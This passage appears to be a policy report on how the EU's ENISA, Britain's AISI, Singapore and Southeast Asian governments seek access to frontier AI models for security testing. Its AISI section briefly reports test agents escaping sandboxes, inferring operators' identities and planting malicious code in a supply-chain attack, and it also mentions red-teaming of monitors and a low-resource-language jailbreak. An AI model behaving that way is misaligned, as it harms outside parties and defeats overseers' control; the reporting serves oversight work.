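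Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic promised American evaluators computing capacity for their tests, staff to work alongside them, and early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security. These terms are much better than any the EU is known to have, and the company agreed to them within three weeks of losing the right to serve foreign users.

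Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was available only to a set of American organisations. Although the legal ban had ended, Anthropic was still consulting the US government before restoring access for Glasswing's foreign partners.

### From July to September

On 1 July, the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and that it would intensify its talks with the company, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

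Six days later the European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan has no legal force, and its most significant measure is a blueprint for giving European organisations structured access to advanced models, according to The Record. Sioli told MEPs on 14 July that the blueprint would help in dealing with developers over "the choice of the trusted users", White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. If the EU can offer developers one list of users who meet common security rules, developers will spend less on separate checks and negotiations.

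Anthropic sent an engineer, Donny Greenberg, to that hearing instead of the head of public policy, whom the committee had asked for. Greenberg described the talks with the Commission, the AI Office and ENISA as constructive. He said the company would keep working with the US government on a framework that foreign customers and governments could rely on. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, told Politico that the hearing showed Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

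On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. According to The New Indian Express, he attributed this to "constructive engagement" with the company and said that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so ENISA received it within about a week. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that ENISA still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

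The wait divides into four periods:

| Period in 2026 | Approximate length | Known obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Early April to 30 May | 8 weeks | Anthropic had made no offer, and the White House opposed a wider release |
| 30 May to 12 June | 2 weeks | The two sides had not agreed on terms or secure access |
| 12 to 30 June | 2.5 weeks | The US order barred foreigners from Mythos 5 |
| 30 June to 10 September | 10 weeks | Talks continued, and Anthropic was still consulting Washington about foreign partners |

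The order was in force for only about a ninth of the wait. The longest period came after the order ended, and it is also the least explained in the public record.

### What ENISA can do with the model

Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, according to The Next Web. If it is the version that other Glasswing partners use, some safeguards may still be on, and ENISA would have the same trouble interpreting a failed test that a paying customer would have.

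Most of the terms are also unknown. Techzine reported that ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes. It is unclear how long ENISA can keep the model, whether it may share results with member states, and how much of its work Anthropic can see. Neither side has said who pays. In June, Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to The Next Web. At those prices, an attempt that used AISI's full limit of 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output, and a hundred attempts could cost over $1 million.

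Regnier mentioned only ENISA in September, so it is unclear whether the AI Office also has access. A developer might willingly help ENISA defend European networks but be reluctant to give the AI Office evidence that could lead to a fine. OpenAI's offer in May explicitly included the AI Office.

### Five explanations for the timing

The size of the EU market hardly changed between April and September, so it cannot explain why access came when it did. It could explain why Anthropic made an offer at all, but not why Britain got access months earlier. The public record contains no threat by the Commission to exclude Anthropic's products. The company may have wanted to protect its European sales even without a threat, but that motive would apply to every large market.

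The timing fits the Commission's enforcement powers somewhat better. Commission officials repeatedly reminded Anthropic of these powers in May, the offer came two months before they took effect on 2 August, and ENISA got access 39 days after that date. A developer that expects a legal demand in August may prefer to settle in June, when it can still choose which agency to admit and on what terms. But if Anthropic reasoned this way, it had good cause to finish the deal before 2 August, and it did not. The powers also belong to the Commission, not ENISA, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover a model that its developer has not put on the EU market. The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether the pressure led to the agreement.

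OpenAI made its offer less than three weeks before Anthropic did, as one would expect if Anthropic feared that a rival would become the EU's preferred partner. The offer also improved the Commission's outside option, since European defenders could start work with another strong model while they waited for Mythos. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told MEPs in May that companies were already successfully repairing their software with less sophisticated models. But Anthropic had been trying to expand Glasswing since April, before OpenAI made its offer, so competition may have affected only the choice of ENISA or the date of the announcement.

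ENISA later waited about a week for access from OpenAI, but more than three months after Anthropic's offer. Both companies faced the same market, law and agency, so the waits should have been similar if any of these had decided the timing. However, OpenAI had just released Astra, while Anthropic has kept Mythos 5 for approved partners. ENISA may have needed little more than a customer's account to start testing Astra, and it is not known whether OpenAI gave it a version with reduced safeguards.

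Security arrangements could account for much of this difference. In early June, European officials said these arrangements were the remaining issue, and Anthropic imposed security requirements on every new Glasswing member. The company also had reason to worry about containment. The day before the Commission's confirmation, it disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Building and checking an isolated environment could easily take a public agency three months. But no one has published when ENISA's environment was ready, so it may have been finished in July and then gone unused.

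The need for Washington's consent is the only one of the five explanations that certainly accounts for part of the delay, because the June order made access to Mythos 5 illegal. It probably also mattered before and after the order. The White House opposed expansion in April, Anthropic consulted it before announcing the larger programme in June, and the company was still discussing foreign partners with it after the controls ended. However, the need for consent does not explain why Anthropic wanted to admit ENISA. It also explains less about OpenAI's case. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June, but there is no report that it opposed the company's offer to the EU in May. Washington may have been stricter with Anthropic because the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

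The last two explanations may also overlap. If the US government feared that China or Russia would get at the model through a foreign agency, a secure facility would have been a way to win its consent. The dates alone do not show whether Anthropic or Washington set the standard that ENISA had to meet. Knowing when other foreign members of Glasswing received Mythos 5 would help. If well-protected European companies had it in July, the remaining delay was probably due mainly to ENISA's own preparations, whereas if all of them waited until September, Washington was probably the main cause.

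Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested a sixth explanation to Schaefer in May. Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, and the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while AISI had a proven record. This would explain why Britain came first, but not why ENISA, which had no comparable record of testing frontier models, received an offer a few weeks later.

On this evidence, the EU's market and its new powers may well have made Anthropic more willing to reach a deal, but they did not bring one quickly and had no visible effect while the US government objected.

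### Can market leverage reach Washington?

A bloc that threatens a developer's sales can influence its home government only through the harm to the developer. Suppose the government values each dollar of the developer's lost profit at $w$ dollars, and puts the security cost of giving the bloc access at $G$. With $q$ and $C$ as before, and $R$ measured as profit, the bloc then needs both

$$qR \ge C \quad \text{and} \quad w\,qR \ge G$$

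Meeting the first condition would persuade the developer, and meeting the second its government. Exclusion from the EU would cost Anthropic an estimated $3.6 billion in profit a year. If Washington cared only about lost tax revenue, $w$ would be 0.21, the federal corporate tax rate, and it would lose at most about $760 million a year. A loss of that size would not persuade a government that believes it is protecting national security. On the day the controls ended, the CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

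$w$ could be much higher, because politicians also care about jobs, investors and American leadership in AI. More than 170 technology executives made the argument about American leadership in an open letter against the order, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). But the order had already led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models worldwide, including from American customers. A government willing to accept that would not have worried much about losing one foreign market.

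The way the order ended also suggests that European pressure had little effect. On 26 June, after refusing Britain and holding talks with the Commission, Washington restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations. If it had been trying to placate its allies, they would probably have been among the first to regain access. Washington's published conditions for lifting the controls concerned Anthropic's cooperation with the US government. Foreign complaints may still have contributed to the return of Fable 5, which most of Anthropic's foreign customers could use.

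Anthropic had good reasons not to fight Washington on Europe's behalf. About two-thirds of its revenue comes from the United States. It was also preparing to go public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that the government would switch its models off again, could have damaged the share sale. A developer that faces threats from both sides will usually give way to the government that can stop all its exports.

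French President Emmanuel Macron made a different kind of threat at the G7 summit in June. "We won't buy any models made by these companies," he said, if someone could switch them off overnight. His threat is more credible than a ban imposed to win access for an evaluator, because buyers protect themselves by avoiding an unreliable supplier. It also gives Washington a reason to be predictable, since each interruption makes every American developer look riskier to foreign customers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile.

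Macron's threat is limited by what Europeans could buy instead. Mistral's models are well behind the best American ones. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic research institute ifo, said in a DW article in June that Europe controls less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States. Building an alternative would take years, and until then, refusing to buy American models would mean using weaker ones. That would put a bank at a serious disadvantage against attackers, who may still use the American models.

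### Chipmaking equipment and other leverage

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make processors for Nvidia, on which most American AI developers depend. The EU could in principle threaten to withhold machines, spare parts or servicing unless Washington let EU evaluators use American models.

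Such a threat would be hard to believe. Existing factories would keep running without new machines, so chip supply would fall only slowly, while an evaluator needs access within weeks. Withholding maintenance would work faster, but it would first hurt Taiwan and South Korea, whose chips Europe also needs. ASML sold about €28 billion of equipment and services in 2024, so each month of lost sales could cost it more than €2 billion. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in California. These harms would be far out of proportion to a few months' access to one model.

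A more plausible bargain concerns China. The Dutch government restricts ASML's exports there, partly because Washington has pressed it to. The Netherlands could threaten to relax those limits, and carrying out that threat would cost Europe less money because ASML would gain sales instead of losing them. But relaxing the limits would also help China build the chips that European governments worry about, and would anger the United States on an issue it takes very seriously. Europe might do better to ask for reliable access to models, among other things, when Washington next wants tighter controls.

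EU members would first have to agree among themselves. The free-rider problem arises again here, because national authorities grant export licences. The Netherlands, which holds most of the leverage, would bear most of the cost and the American anger, while all 27 countries would share the benefit. The EU as a whole has the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows it to restrict trade, investment and public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to interfere with its choices. But a qualified majority of governments must first agree that coercion has taken place. The June order would be a weak case, because Washington barred all foreigners on security grounds and did not ask the EU to change any policy.

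The EU can also try to reduce $G$, the security risk that Washington sees in giving it access. It could let American inspectors check ENISA's test facility, admit only vetted staff, and promise to report any leak immediately. It could also offer something useful, such as early warning of flaws in European software that American companies and agencies run. None of this requires a large market, so a small country with a trusted laboratory could make the same offer. That country might also find it easier to keep its promises than an agency that answers to 27 governments.

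## Access without a bloc: Britain and Singapore

Britain supplies an estimated 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, about a fifth of the EU's share, and no British law requires developers to hand over a model. Yet in April 2026, Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States that had Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star. Singapore, whose market is smaller still, has signed agreements with two American companies, but they give it much less access than Britain has.

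### How AISI got in

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. That November he announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government gave the institute the job of collecting evidence on the risks of advanced AI, so that ministers could base policy on it.

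By February 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before release, according to its list of updates, and had taken on 23 researchers since October. In April Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange experts. The two countries' institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI also opened an office in San Francisco, partly to hire there.

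AISI's later arrangements with developers were voluntary too. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025, for which developers provided "deep system access". Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum that December. Microsoft followed in May 2026 with an agreement on testing high-risk abilities and safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's blog.

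It is hard to tell how complete this access has been. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government gives no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Decoder counted at least 16 models that AISI had tested by April, only three of them before launch, though the count may miss unpublished tests. This secrecy protects developers' launch plans, but it lets a developer withhold a model without anyone outside government noticing.

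### What AISI offers developers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff in October 2026, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its home page. It receives £66 million a year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities, according to its AI Security Institute profile. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the October budget included another £120 million for it. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will get about $10 million this year.

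These specialists find flaws that developers can fix. AISI's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, The Star reports. The team gives its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. It also attacks the monitoring systems that developers use internally to catch misbehaving models. Some of its staff come from the intelligence services and probably know more about real attackers than a company could learn on its own.

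AISI's facilities give it less of an advantage than one might expect. In an experiment it described in April 2026, an AI agent inside an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research. Over the summer, agents in a routine cyber test acted against real people and organisations outside the test environment. One of the models, Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in software that others use, which is known as a supply-chain attack. AISI published an account of the incident, changed its security and said in October that work remained. OpenAI and Anthropic had suffered similar failures in their own tests, so neither could easily demand a perfect record from a government laboratory.

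The incident also helps explain ENISA's long wait. AISI was running Mythos 5 before ENISA got it on 10 September, so Washington was not keeping the model from every foreign government before that date. ENISA's own preparations may therefore have caused more of the delay than the public statements suggest, unless Washington trusted Britain more than the EU.

### The April test of Mythos Preview

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. The second was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22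 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can carry out the attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how reliably it does so. The 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. An evaluator with enough computing power for only two attempts might well have seen both fail, so AISI's computing budget mattered as much as its permission to use the model.

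Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

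AISI could publish within six days of the announcement because it had been building these tests since 2023 and already had older models' scores for comparison. Anthropic had just kept a product off the open market because it was dangerous. It had good reason to welcome the result, since people could have dismissed that decision as advertising until a government body confirmed the danger.

### Why Britain came before the EU

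The Decoder attributes Britain's lead mainly to technical skill. The AI Office had more than 125 staff and its own safety unit, but rigid pay scales and a months-long hiring process made it hard to recruit from industry. AISI can pay above normal government rates, up to £145,000 outside its senior leadership.

AISI was testing unreleased models within months of its founding, however, so skill cannot explain how it first got access. Personal connections probably mattered more. Sunak had dealt directly with the heads of the three companies, and many early recruits had worked at those companies. Ian Hogarth, a co-founder of the institute and now its chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Access then gave the staff experience that made AISI more useful to developers, which helped it get more access. A new institute lacks that experience and has to compete with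 AISI for developers' time.

CAISI's experience also shows that an evaluator doesn't need the biggest team to get access if it belongs to the developers' own government. The Next Web reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give CAISI models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done. That arrangement is voluntary too, and CAISI has no power under it to block a launch.

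Britain's alliance with the United States made joint testing possible, but it did not exempt Britain from the export order in June. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, objected in the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that "now is the time allies are supposed to use it for cyber defence." American trust may be necessary for early access, but it isn't enough. Canada and Australia share intelligence with Washington as closely as Britain does, yet neither government was testing Mythos Preview in April.

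AISI has no regulatory power, so a developer can show it a flaw without handing evidence to an agency that might impose a fine. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urges the government to keep that promise. But when a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 about giving AISI binding powers, the government answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

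Light regulation removes one reason for developers to refuse access, but it does not give them a reason to grant it. ENISA cannot fine developers either, yet it waited five months for access. Most countries have no binding rules for frontier models and no access. The promise of a law may even have helped AISI, since developers can weaken the case for compelling them by cooperating voluntarily. Britain differed from other allies with light rules mainly because it had built a large team of specialists early.

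### The exclusion of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, although it had given comparable American organisations access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that same week, so Britain had not lost all access. But officials in London feared that reviewing frontier models would become "the sole province of Washington", as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) puts it.

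On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the June executive order already provides for a voluntary preview that only the US government receives, before any trusted partner. By late September Anthropic had twice declined, within a month, to submit a model to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

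The White House dropped its request less than three weeks after it became public. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. He had lobbied for the change and credited it to a recent meeting of ministers and technology executives known as the King Charles summit. There is no report that Britain threatened American companies' sales. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

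Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A House of Commons committee has also asked the government, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments are still enough. But a British law would bind only developers and would not stop the US government from forbidding them to comply.

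Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Governments are the right party to negotiate with, but Britain already had such an understanding in the 2024 pact on sharing model access, and the White House still made its request. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more such requests and called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

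Voluntary access could also make an evaluator reluctant to offend developers. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new biosecurity programme. That is three times AISI's regular annual budget, and a government that builds a laboratory around free credits has more to lose if it falls out with the developers. So far AISI has still been willing to publish unfavourable findings. On 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

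### Singapore's two memoranda

Singapore signed its memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June 2026, the day the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Microsoft and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator that also promotes the technology industry, agreed to develop ways of testing AI models, including tests of how safely they work in different languages. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that they will also exchange information on good practice and governance.

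Microsoft can provide only limited access because other companies make most of the strongest models it sells. IMDA pointed out that Microsoft has its own model family, MAI, and sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud platform. A reseller does not normally have the right to remove a model's safeguards or show the model to a government before release, so Singapore would still need the developer's agreement for either.

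The memorandum with Anthropic followed on 14 October. It provides for technical exchanges on evaluating the company's models for safety and security, and for cooperation on building skills and adopting AI responsibly (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*). CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) also lists incident response. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. Like organisations elsewhere, those in Singapore can apply to the company's verification programme for cybersecurity users.

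Singapore got less than its use of Claude and its ties to Anthropic might suggest. It ranks second of 121 countries in use of Claude relative to population, and more than 1,500 government technology staff write software with it. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in Anthropic since September 2025. Anthropic announced the memorandum while opening its Singapore office, its fifth in the Asia-Pacific region, and its managers praised the country's "long track record" in testing models.

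None of these gives Singapore much leverage in seeking access to unreleased models. Use per head is high, but the market is small, and an office with a dozen sales, marketing and finance vacancies is easy to move. Singapore's testing work is a better asset, but much of it serves a different purpose. AI Verify, the testing toolkit that IMDA launched in 2022, helps companies check the AI products they deploy. That work rarely requires early access or reduced safeguards, and it does not show a developer that Singapore can find dangerous abilities the developer's own staff have missed. Singapore also may not have pressed for early access, or Anthropic may have been unable to offer it, since the White House had only just relented over Britain.

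Singapore's leaders have asked for things that a memorandum with one company cannot provide. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has called for an independent global body to govern AI. Senior Minister K. Shanmugam wants developers to share information about AI-related cyber incidents promptly. Sellitto replied that Anthropic would do so as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves the timing to the company. Prompt warnings would help Singapore protect its networks even if it never tested an unreleased model, and providing them would burden a developer less than granting early access.

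### Agreements elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific

Other governments' agreements with developers look more like Singapore's than Britain's. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 on evaluation methods. Its 2026 memorandum with Australia goes further and mentions both joint safety evaluations and sharing findings about new risks, but joint evaluations can take place after release. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with South Korea's science ministry mainly covered data centres and the wider use of AI, and its agreement with India's national AI programme that year covered teaching people to use AI. As announced, none of the four agreements commits the developer to providing access to a model before launch.

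Technical exchange is still useful because an institute that learns how a developer runs its tests can avoid common mistakes and will be better prepared if it gets access. AISI offers similar help. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and in May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings and good practice with the new Australian institute. Sharing a model is harder because AISI would need the developer's permission.

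### Joint tests by the network of institutes

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Singapore, Japan and Kenya, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common evaluation standards.

The network's early joint tests used models that their developers had already released. The first, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. The second compared Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, whose weights were also public, in ten languages. In the third, published in July 2025, the institutes tested agents on fraud, cyberattacks and leaking sensitive information, using public test sets and a mix of open and closed models. These choices let every member run the same tests and compare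 results, and the network did not have to ask a developer for an unreleased model on behalf of all its members.

When AISI tested unreleased models with a partner, as it did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, its only partner was the American institute. The network's members have pooled their methods, but each has had to arrange its own access to models.

### Pooling skill instead of markets

Britain's record suggests that a group of countries could also get access by merging their evaluation teams. Suppose that admitting an evaluator costs a developer 5, and that a team of ten specialists would find flaws worth 1 to the developer, while a team of a hundred would find flaws worth 8. If ten countries each have a team of ten, the developer would lose 4 on each team and refuses them all. If they merge their teams, the developer gains 3 by admitting the merged team, so it has a reason to agree even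 without any threat to its sales. This makes the cost of access $C$ in the earlier bargaining inequality negative.

Most regions could raise the money. Ten countries could match AISI's regular budget for £6.6 million a year each, and the African Union's 55 members could do so for £1.2 million each. Spending it well is harder, since even the AI Office, which acts for 27 countries, struggled to hire. A regional evaluator would need the freedom to pay above civil service rates, and its member countries would have to accept that most of the specialists might work in one city.

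A new evaluator would also have to offer something AISI doesn't. If AISI has already found most of the flaws, a second team of a hundred might find new ones worth only 2, less than the cost of admitting it. Regional knowledge could make up the difference. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests 79 percent of the time by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Speakers of Javanese or Hausa, or engineers who know the region's payment systems or power grids, might find weaknesses that a team in London would miss. IMDA's work with Microsoft on testing in several languages is a start in this direction.

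A developer or its government can withdraw such access at will, as happened to Britain in September. They lose more by doing so when the evaluator is skilled. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out at the time that AISI has more capacity than CAISI, so the developer and Washington both lose information by excluding it. The White House made its request anyway, apparently because it valued a head start in protecting American systems more than that information.

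An evaluator's skill is also easier to lose than a market. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there, and early access to the strongest models is presumably one reason. If a developer shuts out a regional evaluator for a year, the evaluator's best people may leave and its tests will go out of date, so it will have less to offer when it next asks for access.

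## Southeast Asia: bans on Grok and the iPhone 16, and ASEAN as a bargainer

Britain and Singapore made their arrangements with AI developers without threatening the companies' sales. In January 2026, by contrast, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Indonesia had also banned sales of Apple's iPhone 16 for about six months from late 2024. Both companies made concessions, but none included access for an evaluator.

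### The Grok blocks

Users of X, Musk's social network, were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January to demand safeguards against illegal images, according to TechNode Global. X replied on 7 and 9 January. TechNave's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok in Malaysia* reports that the MCMC found the replies insufficient because X relied mostly on users to report bad images and had not dealt with risks in the design of the system.

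On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, as Trajano (2026) notes in *Grok*, a commentary for Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies. All three governments said they would restore access once the companies obeyed local law and installed better safeguards.

| Country | Block began | Block ended | Length | What X or xAI promised |
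|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 days | Concrete steps, in writing, to improve the service and prevent abuse |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days | Extra preventive and security measures, which the MCMC did not describe |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days | To disable features that could produce deepfakes, and to exclude all pornography |

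The date the Philippines ended its ban is slightly uncertain. *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions* (Darang, 2026) dates the end of the ban to 21 January, but *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (Manila Bulletin, 2026) reports that officials announced the decision that day and still had to meet xAI to settle the terms and timing. Malaysia restored access two days after a meeting with X, according to *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* (Digital Policy Alert). Indonesia restored access "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", according to a ministry statement quoted in *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

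X made its main change before the Philippine ban began. On 14 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It also stopped users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal, according to DW.

Pressure from richer markets alone could explain that change. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), had contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to have a service blocked. Kurtenbach's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) describes a worldwide backlash that also included an investigation in California. The EU opened its formal investigation on 26 January, twelve days after the change, according to the European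 Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

Britain benefited from the change without blocking Grok, so a ban was not necessary to get it. But X may have moved faster because two governments had just shown that they would carry out a threat to block Grok. The blocks more clearly led to the promises that came afterwards. The promise to exclude all pornography in the Philippines goes beyond what X announced on 14 January, and SpaceDaily reports that xAI told the government it would modify Grok for the local market. These promises require little of the company, since it can filter images country by country.

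The blocks also caused local users little inconvenience, because ChatGPT and Gemini remained available. This made the threat easy to believe, which is consistent with the bargaining argument that threats to block a product are more credible when it has close substitutes.

The three governments bargained separately, each setting its own terms, and the Philippines reopened its market while the other two were still blocking Grok. Trajano warns that separate bans may leave people unprotected wherever safeguards are weakest, and wants ASEAN to agree on common expectations for AI providers. In this case, though, joint bargaining seems unlikely to have added much. Once xAI had built a filter for one country, it could extend it to the next with little extra work, so even a fairly small market could ask for it.

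### Indonesia and the iPhone 16

Indonesia requires phones sold there to have 40 percent local content. Apple had not met the requirement, and in October 2024 the government banned sales of the iPhone 16, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia agrees to terms with Apple to lift iPhone sales ban* (2025). Lim (2025), in *Indonesia’s ‘staggering’ growth puts Jakarta in a strong position*, dates the ban to September, when Apple launched the phone elsewhere. Phones need a local-content certificate before they can go on sale, so officials could block the iPhone 16 by withholding the certificate, without having to justify a new ban on a popular product.

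Apple raised its offer a hundredfold in about two months. Fortune (2024) reported that Apple proposed a $10 million investment in early November, and later almost $100 million over two years. Indonesia rejected the second offer, saying it lacked "fairness". Apple then offered $1 billion for a factory to make AirTags, its small tracking devices. Fortune's *Indonesia keeps its iPhone 16 sales ban* (2025) reported on 8 January that the government was still keeping the ban. According to AppleInsider, the industry minister said AirTags do not count towards the quota because they are not part of an iPhone.

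The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 26 February 2025. Apple agreed to an accessories plant in Bandung, another plant in Batam to help produce AirTags, and a semiconductor research centre, according to a ministry statement quoted by Fortune (2025). The ministry could then process the certificates "immediately", as Tasyarani (2025) reports in *Indonesia, Apple agree to lift iPhone 16 sales ban*. Sales were due to begin on 11 April, according to AppleInsider.

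The settlement may be worth much less than the often-repeated $1 billion. The only plant with a stated price in the announcement was the one in Batam, at $150 million. Neither side published the full terms. The plants were for accessories and AirTags, not iPhone parts. Indonesia had used its local-content rule to obtain other investment it wanted.

Lim attributes Indonesia's strong position to its growth. A company that expects many more Indonesians to be able to afford its phones in ten years has reason to pay to stay in the market now. The public could also tolerate the ban because other brands were on sale and some people brought in the new iPhone illegally. Customs officers were destroying smuggled iPhones by late November.

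Indonesia may find it harder to win another concession by banning a product. In a joint statement with the United States in July 2025, five months after the settlement with Apple, it agreed to exempt American companies and goods from local-content requirements in return for lower American tariffs. Those requirements were the basis for the iPhone 16 ban.

### Whether anyone asked for access

There is no sign that any of these governments asked for a model to test, so the cases do not show that developers would have refused. The governments also did not need one for the problem they faced, because anyone with an account could check whether Grok would undress a person in a photograph. Darang reports that Philippine agencies made their own technical assessment of Grok's image features. Ordinary use would have been enough for much of that work, though testing for dangerous abilities would have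 required more access.

Indonesia's market looks large enough to win modest access. On the earlier estimates, Anthropic makes about $260 million a year in profit there. A block as long as the one on Grok would cost it around $16 million, about three times the assumed $5 million cost of admitting an evaluator. If Anthropic were certain that refusing would lead to a block, it should agree to tests of a finished model. Malaysia could likewise have refused to restore Grok until xAI showed how it had tested its new filter. That condition would have followed naturally from the MCMC's complaint about the system's design.

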